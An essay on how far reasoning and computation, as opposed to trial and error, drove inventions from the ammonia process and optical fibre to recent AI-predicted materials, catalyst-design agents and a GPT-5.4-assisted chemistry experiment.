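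Bosch tried other metals, but hydrogen either destroyed them or passed straight through. He then noticed that the wall had to contain the gas and withstand the pressure, but that one piece of metal didn't have to do both. In 1911 he put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong steel jacket and drilled small holes through the jacket. The lining held back nearly all the gas, and the little hydrogen that seeped through escaped by the holes before it could attack the jacket. The lining became brittle, but the jacket held it in place, and the first reactor built this way worked.

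No one had predicted the damage, and it would have been hard to predict because nobody had kept steel in hot hydrogen at 200 atmospheres for days. Once Bosch had two burst tubes and a microscope, he needed a good idea more than he needed many more tests. This reasoning between experiments is the part of the story that best supports the case for machine intelligence.

BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913, ten years after Haber began work. Plants still use the high temperatures and pressures that he and Nernst argued about. A newer reactor runs above 400°C and 150 atmospheres, with walls of a modern alloy that hydrogen doesn't attack (BASF, 2013). A century of further trials has improved nearly everything in the plant but hasn't produced a catalyst that makes the high pressure unnecessary.

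### Szilard's chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear energy would become practical if a neutron could break up an atomic nucleus and release two more neutrons. Those two would release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be 2⁸⁰ neutrons, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard didn't know of any material that met his condition. He patented the idea, favoured beryllium at first, and later tested indium without success. By December 1938 he had lost hope, and he suggested that the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms, so the uranium nuclei must have split.

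Experiment identified the element, uranium, but the experiment had first been done years before fission was discovered. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, and hardly anyone followed it up. A reasoner who took every explanation of Fermi's results seriously might have discovered fission four years sooner.

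Fermi and Szilard's team ran the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942, nine years after Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. They had to find graphite almost free of boron, which absorbs neutrons. German physicists had measured less pure graphite and concluded that no graphite would work.

### Glass that nobody had made

In the 1960s, Charles Kao, an engineer at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories in England, wanted to send telephone calls as light through glass fibres, but the glass of the time absorbed far too much light. He too had to choose whether to judge a material by the available samples or by its physical limits.

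Engineers measure the loss of light in glass in decibels per kilometre (dB/km). With a loss of α dB/km, the share of light left after L kilometres is 10^(−αL/10), so a total loss of 20 dB leaves 1%. Kao's Nobel lecture, *Sand from Centuries Past* (2009), gives a loss of 200 dB/km for the clearest glass of 1966. Chynoweth, of Bell Laboratories, puts some of the best optical glasses of that year at several thousand dB/km. The higher figure fits better with Kao's remark that the glass limited transmission to a few metres, since at 200 dB/km about 1% of the light would get through 100 metres.

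Kao and his colleague George Hockham divided the loss of light in glass into three parts. The glass itself absorbs some light, mostly in the infrared. Impurities such as iron absorb more, and the rest scatters off tiny irregularities that remain when the glass sets. They estimated that scattering could be as low as 1 dB/km, so nearly all of the loss in existing glass had to come from impurities, which a manufacturer might remove. In their 1966 paper, they forecast that glass with about one part per million of iron would lose some 20 dB/km, which was low enough for a useful system but still twenty times the estimated loss from scattering.

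According to The Register (2016), Rudolf Kompfner at Bell Laboratories also knew that impurities caused the signal loss in glass. But he found that the best glass he could get lost thousands of decibels per kilometre, so he stayed with hollow pipes for carrying the signals. Kao records that Bell stopped its work on hollow light pipes in 1972 and abandoned its rival system of microwave pipes in 1975.

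Theory alone persuaded few people, and checking it was difficult. Kao could get pure samples only about 20 centimetres long. At 20 dB/km, a sample that short loses less than 0.1% of the light, and a smear on its surface could cause a greater loss. The best commercial instruments could not detect losses below about 43 dB/km. Kao's team built their own instrument and improved it until it could detect losses of 4.3 dB/km. In 1968 and 1969 they reported a loss of only 5 dB/km in a sample of very pure silica. By his account, this measurement changed attitudes in the field.

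| Glass | Loss (dB/km) | Distance at which 1% of the light is left |
|---|---|---|
| Good optical glass in 1966, by Chynoweth's account | several thousand | a few metres |
| Target set in 1966 | 20 | 1 km |
| Silica sample, 1968–69 | 5 | 4 km |
| First low-loss fibre, 1970 | 17 | 1.2 km |
| Improved fibre, 1972 | 4 | 5 km |
| Fibre in 1979 | 0.2 | 100 km |

The American glassmaker Corning made the fibres of 1970 and 1972. Its chemists built up silica from vapour, which leaves most of the metals behind, instead of purifying ordinary glass. Light stays in a fibre only if the core bends it slightly more than the surrounding glass does, so the chemists also had to add something to the core without spoiling its clarity. Titanium met the target, and germanium did much better. Kao and Hockham had explained in their paper how the core and its surroundings should differ, but not which element would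 produce that difference.

The theory was too cautious in one respect, because losses could fall below its figure of 1 dB/km. Scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength reduces it sixteenfold. Engineers moved from red light to infrared light of about 1.55 micrometres. Dong and Samson's *Optical fibers materials fabrication* puts the limit set by scattering at that wavelength at about 0.2 dB/km, a hundredth of the loss that Kao and Hockham had hoped for.

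### Rubber and plastic without a theory

Many important processes began without such calculation. Charles Goodyear, an American inventor, spent about five years in the 1830s mixing raw rubber with whatever he could get, trying to keep it from melting in summer and cracking in winter. In 1839, by the usual account, some rubber mixed with sulphur touched a hot stove and charred like leather instead of melting. He then spent years finding the right amounts and heating times. Chemists of his day didn't know that rubber consists of long chain molecules, so nobody could have worked out that sulphur would tie the chains together.

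The discovery of Ziegler–Natta catalysts, which make much of the world's plastic, began with a failed experiment. In 1953 the German chemist Karl Ziegler and his students were using aluminium compounds to join ethylene molecules into chains. In one experiment, the reaction stopped after joining only two molecules. They eventually blamed traces of nickel left in the steel vessel and began testing other metals for the same effect. Some had it, but zirconium and titanium instead produced the very long chains that make up polyethylene. These catalysts worked at ordinary pressure, whereas the existing process needed more than 1,000 atmospheres. The Italian chemist Giulio Natta soon used similar catalysts to make polypropylene.

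Thermodynamics could have shown in advance that this process was possible. Joining ethylene into polyethylene lowers the free energy at room temperature and ordinary pressure, so the old method's high pressure was not a physical requirement. Anyone who did that calculation would have known that there was room for a better catalyst, as there is today for ammonia, but the calculation would not have led them to titanium.

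Luck played a smaller part than the stories suggest. Goodyear had been testing additives for years, and Ziegler's students followed up a disappointing result instead of cleaning the vessel and starting again. In both cases the accident supplied a lead, and a long series of deliberate tests turned it into a process. A laboratory run by a machine could make use of such accidents too, if it were built to flag unexpected results.

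### Counting where innovations come from

Two studies in the 1960s tried to measure how much inventions owe to science. Project Hindsight, a study by the US Department of Defense, traced about 700 pieces of research behind 20 weapons systems and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. TRACES, a 1968 study for the US National Science Foundation, traced about 340 pieces of research behind five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill. It classed about 70% as research done with no product in mind.

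The two studies differ mainly because Project Hindsight looked back about 20 years and TRACES about 50. For example, a history of synthetic ammonia that starts in 1909 consists mostly of catalyst tests and burst tubes, but one that starts fifty years earlier also includes the development of chemical thermodynamics. The sponsors' interests may also have influenced the results, since the Department of Defense, which sponsored Hindsight, mostly paid for applied work, while the National Science Foundation, which sponsored TRACES, mostly paid for basic research.

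Neither study shows whether a machine could invent better methods by reasoning from physics, because "science" in both includes experiment as well as reasoning. Haber's equilibrium measurements, for example, would count as science even though they were experiments done in a furnace. A more useful study would take a fair sample of processes and record whether a calculation came before the first working version of each, and how many trials followed.

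### Which delays better reasoning could have shortened

| Invention | What people worked out beforehand | What they found by trial | From theory to working version | Main mistake on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engine | Ignition by compression; high efficiency | Workable pressure; fuel injection | 1892 to 1897 | Constant-temperature combustion left little useful work |
| Ammonia | Temperature and pressure | Iron catalyst; lined reactor | 1905 to 1913, with 20,000 tests | Nernst's constant for hydrogen |
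| Nuclear reactor | The condition for a chain reaction | Uranium; pure graphite | 1933 to 1942 | Szilard's hopes for beryllium |
| Optical fibre | Loss without impurities | Silica made from vapour; germanium in the core | 1966 to 1970 | Scattering limit set too high |

In all four cases, people used theory to decide where to look and what to rule out, then found the material that worked by trial. Without the equilibrium figures, Mittasch's team might have run its tests at ordinary pressure. It could then have tested 20,000 materials and learned very little, because even the best imaginable catalyst would have produced only 0.12% ammonia at 500°C.

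The delays had different causes, and a better reasoner would have shortened some more than others. Diesel's main error could have been found by calculation in 1892. Fermi's 1934 results already contained the evidence for fission. Kompfner could have reasoned as Kao did. In each case somebody had the necessary facts, or could easily have got them, and drew the wrong conclusion or none. Supporters of machine invention can fairly cite such cases, and there are probably many more in records that nobody has reread.

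In 1909 no one could calculate how nitrogen behaves on an iron surface, and no record existed of what hot compressed hydrogen does to steel over several days. A superhuman chemist at BASF would therefore still have needed a laboratory to find the iron catalyst and to learn that hydrogen damages steel. But the chemist might have chosen the tests better, perhaps finding the catalyst after 300 materials instead of a few thousand, and might have tested a strip of steel in hydrogen before building a reactor from it.

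These inventions all succeeded, as did Tsiolkovsky's rocket and Clarke's satellites, but Haber also worked on a less successful project. On 6 March 1908 he signed two agreements with BASF, one for ammonia synthesis and the other, with his colleague Adolf König, for making nitrates with an electric arc. Both processes were physically possible, and Haber thought the arc was more promising. By the end of the year BASF had shifted its attention to ammonia.

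## Materials and catalysts predicted by computer, and what laboratories found

Mittasch's team at BASF had to find its ammonia catalyst by trial and error. Chemists can now make rough calculations for almost any simple solid, and programs trained on those calculations can sort through millions of candidates. Laboratories have tested enough of the predictions to give some idea of how often they are right. The success rate depends a great deal on whether the prediction is that a crystal can exist, that it has a certain property, or that it will make a good catalyst.

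### Superconductors under pressure

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a critical temperature, which for most superconducting metals is close to absolute zero. In 2014 a group in China calculated that hydrogen sulphide, a gas at room temperature and pressure, would superconduct at about 80 K (−193°C) under 1.6 million atmospheres. Later that year another Chinese group calculated 191 to 204 K for H₃S, a related compound with more hydrogen, at about 2 million atmospheres. Mikhail Eremets's group in Germany followed up the 80 K prediction by squeezing hydrogen sulphide between two diamonds, and in 2015 reported superconductivity at 203 K, a record at the time.

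The hydrogen sulphide had broken up under the pressure and formed H₃S. The prediction that prompted the experiment was more than 120 degrees too low because it assumed that the compound stayed intact. The prediction for H₃S was almost exactly right.

Superconductivity in compressed hydrogen compounds is unusually well suited to calculation. A crystal of H₃S repeats a pattern of only four atoms, and physicists have had a theory of this kind of superconductor since 1957. They search by computer for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, then calculate how it vibrates and how strongly the vibrations pair up the electrons. They usually choose one number, for how strongly the electrons repel each other, from experience within a narrow range. Practical work on materials rarely gets closer to pure derivation. In 2017 theorists predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct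 at up to about 280 K, and within two years laboratories measured 250 to 260 K. But these superconductors work only at more than a million atmospheres, so they can't be used in power cables.

More recent searches often start with a trained model. CHIP's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026) reports that researchers used machine learning to pick out promising compounds and first-principles calculations to check them. A team at Rice University then made two, YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂, which superconduct at 0.81 and 0.95 K. The niobium–titanium wire in hospital scanners works up to about 9 K, so the new compounds won't replace it.

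### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold predicts protein shapes largely from data, rather than by calculating the forces among thousands of atoms as the protein chain folds. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured, and it compares the sequences of related proteins. When one building block of a protein changes during evolution, a block that touches it in the folded shape often changes too, so comparing species gives clues about which parts of the chain lie together.

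In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a regular contest, asked competitors to predict the structures of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories had measured these structures but not yet published them. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and about two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90, a level roughly as accurate as an experiment. The test was unusually fair because nobody could adjust a program to fit the answers and the organisers compared every prediction with a measurement.

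Catalysis has no collection of data comparable to the protein structures used to train AlphaFold. A protein structure is a list of atomic positions that any laboratory can use, but a catalyst's performance depends on the gas, the temperature, the reactor and how the powder was prepared. Laboratories would have to measure catalyst performance in a consistent way before anyone could build a similar program for catalysts.

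### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. The predictions were about energy, since chemists call a crystal stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. GNoME altered known crystals, for example by swapping elements, and a neural network estimated the energy of each result. Calculations with density functional theory (DFT) then checked the best candidates, and the results were used to train the network further. About 381,000 of the new crystals remained stable when compared with each other as well as with known ones.

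By the end, more than 80% of the structures that the network proposed passed the DFT check. That rate is impressive, but it measures agreement with another calculation, at absolute zero. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals in the laboratory. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are right, though those researchers evidently hadn't needed GNoME's help.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list of predicted crystals and found little evidence of any that were at once new, credible and useful. An industrial material must do much more than exist in the right arrangement of atoms.

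### The A-Lab dispute

On the same day, a group at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tried to make predicted compounds. A model trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the product from the way it scattered X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target compound, the system tried another recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, or 71%, in 17 days.

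The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues examined the products one by one and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They objected that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the predictions ignored disorder. A standard calculation gives every atom a definite position, so it might predict a crystal in which two similar metals alternate. In a furnace the two metals often mix at random, and the mixed version may be a compound chemists have known for decades. The X-ray patterns of the two versions can differ by only a few faint lines.

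Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could have analysed the data better, but that the aim was to show what a laboratory could do on its own. In a formal *Author Correction* in 2026, the Berkeley group acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, the group now stands by 36 of the 40 successes it reported from 57 targets, and calls the other four inconclusive. It also uses "novel" only for materials that were new to the prediction platform. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

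The corrected rate of 63% is still a respectable result for a test of whether a machine can choose a workable recipe. It is weak evidence that a machine can find materials nobody has made, because chemists may already know a compound that is new to the program. A similar problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft program that generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers made one of its designs and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target. In 2026 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt reported that the compound was already in MatterGen's training data.

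More careful predictions have done better. In 2015 Gautier, Zunger and colleagues considered 400 unreported compounds from one family of three-element solids and calculated that 54 should be stable. They made 15 of the 54, and X-rays confirmed the predicted structure of all 15. They chose a small family that chemists understood well, and people checked the results.

*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that computers predict materials orders of magnitude faster than laboratories synthesize them, and that automated equipment hasn't changed the overall rate of discovery much. One reason is that published recipes often leave out details that matter, and sometimes nobody knows which details those are.

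### One missing reaction

Predicting a catalyst is harder than predicting a crystal, because a chemist has to know everything that can happen on the catalyst's surface. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Hydrogen Pathway That Could Transform CO2* describes how a team at the Indian Institute of Science studied the reaction of carbon dioxide and hydrogen on copper, which can produce methanol. The team used quantum calculations to build a model with 152 reaction steps, which is a large number. For the same reaction, *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose MachineLearning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis* (2026) uses four pathways with a total of 42 energy barriers.

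The model with 152 steps wrongly predicted that the main product would be formic acid. The team then trained machine-learning models to estimate barriers and used software to list the single-step changes that could occur among 105 substances on the surface, which gave 9,389 steps. The larger model correctly predicted that methanol and carbon monoxide would be major products. It also predicted that about forty times as much carbon dioxide would react. Laboratories in India and Singapore supplied the experimental checks.

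An example shows how a single missing step can reverse a prediction. Suppose a substance on the copper surface can either leave the surface as formic acid, with an energy barrier of 25 kcal/mol, or go on to become methanol, with a barrier of 28. At 250°C, a difference of 3 kcal/mol makes one reaction 18 times as fast as the other, so the model predicts that about 95% of the product is formic acid. If the modeller overlooked another route to methanol with a barrier of 22, that route is 18 times as fast as the escape of formic acid, and about 95% of the product is actually methanol.

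Leaving out a step has the same effect as giving it an infinite barrier, which is a far bigger error than getting a known barrier wrong by a few kcal/mol. More accurate calculations of the original 152 steps wouldn't have corrected it. The formic acid result was understandable, though. Other work suggests that formic acid covers much of a working copper surface, so a model with too few steps that convert it into something else would naturally predict it as the final product.

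*Maszyny pomogły chemikom. CO2 będzie można zamienić w paliwo* (Spider's Web, 2026) points out that the fortyfold increase is a difference between two computer models, and that nobody has made a catalyst that yields forty times as much fuel. The team also knew the right products beforehand. Matching the main products and the amount of carbon dioxide converted is a limited check on thousands of estimated barriers, because many of them could be wrong without affecting the result.

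The study unexpectedly found that in several important steps, hydrogen seems to react as a whole molecule, without first splitting into atoms on the copper. The team recalculated these steps with quantum mechanics and got the same result. This suggests that a catalyst that binds hydrogen molecules more strongly might make more methanol, but the idea still needs to be tested.

The method is encouraging for designing catalysts by machine, because software can list thousands of possible steps, including ones a person might skip out of boredom or habit. But it listed only reactions among 105 chosen substances. If an important reaction involves another substance, the larger model leaves it out, which is the same fault the smaller model had.

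### CatDT's simulated catalyst

Several groups have now put language models in charge of such calculations. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (Song, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) describes CatDT, a system in which eight AI agents direct 27 scientific programs. A user supplies a crystal structure and a sentence naming the reaction. The system works out which faces of the crystal would be exposed and how the hot gas would rearrange them, then searches for reaction routes, calculates their energy barriers and predicts the speed of the whole reaction. The agents choose what to calculate but do not generate any of the numbers themselves.

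Barriers are the hardest part because the program must guess how the atoms are arranged before and after each step. CatDT records its failures and uses that record in later guesses. During training on 600 surfaces, the share of acceptable guesses rose from 41% to 84%, but only about 65% of cases ended with a plausible barrier.

Song and colleagues tested CatDT on seven catalysts that other groups had already studied. For the ruthenium catalyst that makes ammonia, they compared its results mostly with older calculations. Some of the comparisons with experiment are below, along with CatDT's own proposal.

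| Catalyst | Quantity | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copper atoms on zirconium oxide | Methanol molecules per site per hour | 1.27 | about 1.4 |
| Nickel–gallium | Carbon monoxide made per methanol | 3.1 | about 1.5 |
| Palladium–molybdenum | Energy barrier | 87 kJ/mol | 28 kJ/mol |
| Nickel coated with titanium oxide | Propylene molecules per site per second | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Nickel coated with titanium oxide | Energy barrier | 54 kJ/mol | 50 kJ/mol |
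| Nickel coated with zirconium oxide (CatDT's proposal) | Propylene molecules per site per second | 1.63 | no measurement |

The predicted barrier for the palladium–molybdenum catalyst was 87 kJ/mol, about three times the measured 28 kJ/mol, although Song and colleagues state that every prediction fell between half and twice the measured value. They point out that 87 is close to the 78 kJ/mol measured for a different catalyst, which the original experimenters had used for comparison. But the palladium–molybdenum catalyst attracted attention because it makes methanol at room temperature. At 25°C, with everything else equal, overestimating the barrier by 59 kJ/mol makes the reaction look about 20 billion times too slow, so a chemist who relied on the simulation would have rejected this catalyst. It was also the benchmark with no earlier calculation of the mechanism to compare with, so it most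 resembled the search for a new catalyst.

The proposed catalyst is meant to turn propane into propylene, an ingredient of plastics. Plants often use platinum and tin for this reaction. CatDT simulated more than twenty materials in five rounds, and the agents used each round's results to choose the next batch. They settled on nickel under a thin layer of zirconium oxide. In simulation, it makes almost nothing but propylene and is about five times as active as the platinum–tin reference. Its raw materials cost about a thirtieth as much. All the results for this catalyst are simulated, and Song and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether it can be made.

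The best of many simulated results is also likely to be an overestimate. Suppose twenty candidates were equally active, and each simulated speed was typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The best-looking one would appear about 3.6 times as active as it really was. A fivefold lead is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but it is enough to justify making a few grams of the material. Laboratory tests would also show how quickly carbon deposits shut the catalyst down, a chronic problem in propane plants.

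Autocata, a similar system, left important reactions out of its search. In *Autocata*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked it for catalysts to turn carbon dioxide into methanol. It had no model for carbon dioxide or for one of the first substances formed from it, so it told the user and started from carbon monoxide, skipping the opening steps of the reaction. It then generated about 60,000 structures and found 91 materials to which, by its calculations, all six remaining substances would stick. The published candidates have not been made in a laboratory, and sticking to a surface is only a small part of being a good catalyst.

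Agents have done better with small organic molecules. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation*, gave their system, ARCHE, the ingredients and conditions of a published reaction that can form two mirror-image products, but withheld the mechanism and results. Within a day, ARCHE found all nine of the published high-energy structures that the molecules pass through, and three more. It calculated an energy difference of 1.9 kcal/mol between the routes to the two products, which corresponds to 96% of one form. The measured share was 94%, which implies a difference of 1.6 kcal/mol.

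Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026), in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, counted 61 AI agents for computational chemistry by August 2026, only a few of which handle reaction barriers. In tests, an early agent built by Dral's group succeeded in 99.6% of single calculations, but its success rate fell to 70.9% and then 45.6% as the tasks left it more decisions. Newer agents are better, but an agent that makes a long series of decisions still has many chances to go wrong.

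### Looking for one that beats the industrial standard

In 2014 a Danish and American team used calculations to look for alloys that would bind the ingredients of methanol about as strongly as the best catalysts do. The most promising was the nickel–gallium alloy in the table. The team made it and found that, at atmospheric pressure, it produced at least as much methanol as the industrial copper catalyst and much less unwanted carbon monoxide. But methanol plants run at much higher pressures, and twelve years later they still use copper catalysts.

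AZoM's *Rationalized Indium Oxide Catalysts for Hydrogenation of CO2 to Methanol* (2020) reports that researchers in Shanghai calculated which face of an indium oxide crystal would work best for turning CO2 into methanol, and picked one that chemists had rarely studied. Of the four versions of the catalyst they made, the one that mostly exposed that face was the most active and the most selective. It made about 0.35 grams of methanol an hour per gram of catalyst, more than any catalyst then known for the reaction, including copper. But it did so at 360°C, hotter than a normal methanol plant, so the result doesn't show that an operator should switch.

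The new catalysts of 2026 each lack some part of what the argument needs:

- KAUST's *Clean jet fuel chemistry takes flight* (2026) announces record performance in turning carbon dioxide directly into jet fuel, from a search that combined machine learning with experiments. The experiments guided the search, so this wasn't a prediction made beforehand, and the record is over other research catalysts.
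- *Design rules for ternary CO2 hydrogenation catalysts via literature-sourced network construction* (2026) describes how researchers arranged published results into a network, picked out two combinations of nickel, manganese and a third metal, and took them to the laboratory. The comparison was not with an operating plant.
- Chemical Online (2026) reports a catalyst that makes methanol from carbon dioxide at much lower temperatures than conventional industrial ones. That is the kind of improvement manufacturers want, but it isn't clear that calculation identified the catalyst before anyone made it.

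No catalyst reported in 2026 seems to have been clearly predicted by computer and then to have outperformed a standard industrial catalyst under plant conditions. Some of the catalysts predicted this year may still do so, since a fair test of a catalyst's lifetime takes months.

The strongest general AI models haven't closed the gap either. In November 2026 the startup Discovered Materials offered $1 million for solutions to five problems in materials science. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the company first gave leading models several days on each problem, with internet access, and they made little headway. The company's co-founder blamed the difficulty of stating such problems precisely enough to get a yes-or-no answer. But a few days is a short trial, and these models have solved mathematical problems that people had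 failed to solve for decades.

### What a hit rate is worth

| Prediction | How many predicted | How many tested or made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity of H₃S | 1 | 1 | Confirmed, within the predicted range |
| AlphaFold's protein shapes (2020) | about 100 | all | About two-thirds scored above 90 |
| Stable three-element solids (2015) | 54 | 15 made | 15 had the predicted structure |
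| GNoME's stable crystals | 381,000 | 736 made independently | Most of the rest untested |
| A-Lab's targets, as corrected | 57 | 57 | 36 made, not all new to chemistry |
| Best face of indium oxide | 1 | 4 catalysts made | The one with that face did best |
| CatDT's propane catalysts | more than 20 | the new proposals untested | Leading candidate only simulated |

The percentages are not comparable. According to a figure cited in *Beyond Structure* (2026), chemists have made about 2% of more than 50,000 calculated compounds. Nobody has tried to make most of them, so this is not a 98% failure rate. The figure reflects chemists' time and interest at least as much as the accuracy of the calculations. The result of 15 out of 15 for the three-element solids could overstate accuracy, because it covers only the compounds that the team managed to make.

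A hit rate of one in ten would be very useful to a laboratory. If candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − 0.9^N, so 22 tests give a 90% chance of a success. At $50,000 a test, that costs $1.1 million. The same hit rate would be useless to a company that built plants without testing anything first. If each plant cost $300 million, the company would spend $3 billion on average for every one that worked.

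How much the computer contributes depends on how well the laboratory would have done without it. Suppose one in ten of the computer's candidates works, but only one in a thousand works when chemists choose at random. The chemists would need about 2,300 tests for a 90% chance of finding one that works. With tests of 1,000 hours in a single reactor, the computer cuts the search from 263 years to two and a half. If chemists choosing by experience would also have been right one time in ten, the computer saves no time. Few studies include such a comparison, and the A-Lab's 63% success rate would be more informative if human chemists had chosen recipes for the same 57 targets.

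An industrial catalyst must be possible to make, active and durable, so the success rates for these requirements also multiply together. Suppose, using invented but not unreasonable figures, that laboratories can make 60% of the predicted materials, that one in ten of those is as active as predicted, and that one in twenty of those survives a year in plant gas. Then only three predictions in a thousand lead to a usable catalyst. Predicting perfectly which materials can exist would raise that number to five, while predicting perfectly which catalysts last would raise it to sixty. Most of the effort so far has gone into predicting existence and activity, because those are easier to calculate.

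None of these figures includes the good candidates that a computer rejects. Laboratory tests soon show when a recommended material doesn't work, but nobody tests the materials that the program ranked last. A program that modelled only pure iron might have rejected iron as an ammonia catalyst, although impure iron turned out to be the best. To catch such mistakes, a laboratory has to test some of the materials that the program ranks low.

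## AI systems that propose reactions and test them in robotic laboratories

A robotic laboratory makes it practical to test candidates that a model rates as doubtful. In 2026, one such test led to a useful discovery in medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had suggested trying an additive called TEMPO, with low confidence that it would help, and it was the only one of ten that clearly did.

Earlier robotic laboratories, such as the A-Lab, worked on ideas that scientists gave them. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese version of a TechCrunch report, describes a laboratory that the startup Molecule.one built mainly for AI models. The company has since run two projects there, one with OpenAI and one with Google DeepMind, in which a model also chose what to investigate, within limits that people set.

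### A reaction that wastes its ingredients

Chan–Lam coupling attaches a ring of carbon atoms to a nitrogen atom, a bond that many medicines contain. The difficult version starts with a primary sulfonamide, which has an NH₂ group attached to sulphur, and a boronic acid, which has the ring attached to boron:

R–SO₂–NH₂ + ring–B(OH)₂ → R–SO₂–NH–ring

R stands for the rest of the molecule. A copper catalyst picks up the ring and the nitrogen, bonds them together and releases the product. This leaves the copper with extra electrons, which an oxidant must remove before the copper can catalyze the reaction again. Chemists usually use oxygen from the air as the oxidant.

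Oxidation also causes much of the waste. It can replace the boron with oxygen, which turns the boronic acid into a phenol that cannot form the product. The sulphur group makes the nitrogen slow to react, so a lot of boronic acid is oxidised before it can couple.

Strambeanu, Leonard, Doyle and colleagues (2025) had already combined robotic screening with data science to look for better conditions. *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, the OpenAI project's preprint by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, reports that the earlier team ran 3,904 reactions. The OpenAI project took its starting conditions from that team's work.

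### How TEMPO got onto the list

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that the first prompt came on 4 March and that results were shared with outside chemists on 4 June. Scientists wrote prompts asking whether a general strategy could improve a certain type of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists then read the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test.

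OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* makes public part of the reasoning behind the successful proposal. It is a rewritten summary, so it is weaker evidence than the original text would be, but it includes many wrong turns. The model began with greener solvents for a different class of ingredients. It first set sulfonamides aside because their products might be hard to identify, but later chose them because chemists had published few examples and because an instrument can tell products with one ring from those with two by their masses.

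Chemists then told the model to keep the sulfonamides and vary the reaction conditions. It considered different copper salts, bases and additives before settling on oxidants. In its plan at the end of this round, it predicted that two mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone, would restore the copper without destroying much boronic acid.

That plan left out TEMPO, a stable compound with an unpaired electron that chemists already used with copper to oxidise alcohols. Some earlier drafts had included it, one as "an uncertain mechanistic probe", meaning a way to learn how the reaction works. In the last round, chemists asked only for small refinements. The model restored TEMPO and dropped hydrogen peroxide and a salt called Oxone, which can cause trouble in tiny vessels.

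OpenAI's announcement accurately credits the model with suggesting that mild oxidants, including TEMPO, could improve the reaction, but it makes the prediction sound firmer than it was. Stan Kamil Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that if fewer experiments had been available, the model would probably have given TEMPO low priority and missed the discovery.

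### 10,080 small reactions

Molecule.one's own AI system, Maria, turned the proposal into instructions for the robots. Chemists made some corrections, the largest being to avoid a solvent that might react with the stronger oxidants. They also prepared supplies and helped with basic laboratory work.

The experiment differed a good deal from the model's last plan. The plan called for 500 pairs of ingredients and usually one copper atom per hundred sulfonamide molecules. The laboratory tested 96 pairs, made from 12 sulfonamides and 8 boronic acids, and got its best results with ten or twenty times as much copper. It tested every pair under 53 sets of conditions in the first round and 52 in the second. Each reaction took place in 28.6 microlitres of liquid, about half a drop.

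| Conditions | Copper atoms per 100 sulfonamide molecules | Mean yield | Reactions with a yield above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, air only | 10 | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| First round, one TEMPO per sulfonamide | 10 | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| Second round, air only | 20 | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Second round, two TEMPO per sulfonamide | 20 | 25.2% | 37.5% |

Of the model's two top choices, NMO did about as well as air alone or slightly better, while benzoquinone made the yield much worse. The model correctly identified the main danger, that strong oxidants might destroy the boronic acid, and most of them did. It had picked a good question, but robotic experiments were needed to answer it.

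GPT-5.4 analysed the first results and proposed the second round, which varied the amount of TEMPO and tested similar compounds. A cheaper one, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked nearly as well as TEMPO. Another, 4-oxo-TEMPO, did much worse, although it differs from TEMPO only in having an oxygen atom in place of two hydrogens.

In the second round, TEMPO raised the average yield from about 17% to 25% and cut the product of the wasteful reaction from 37% to 30%. If the two reactions compete directly for the boronic acid, the change in their ratio corresponds to an energy difference of about 0.4 kcal/mol at 60°C. This figure is rough because it comes from averages over many pairs, but it is well below 1 kcal/mol, the margin of error that chemists call chemical accuracy, so nobody could have calculated the effect reliably.

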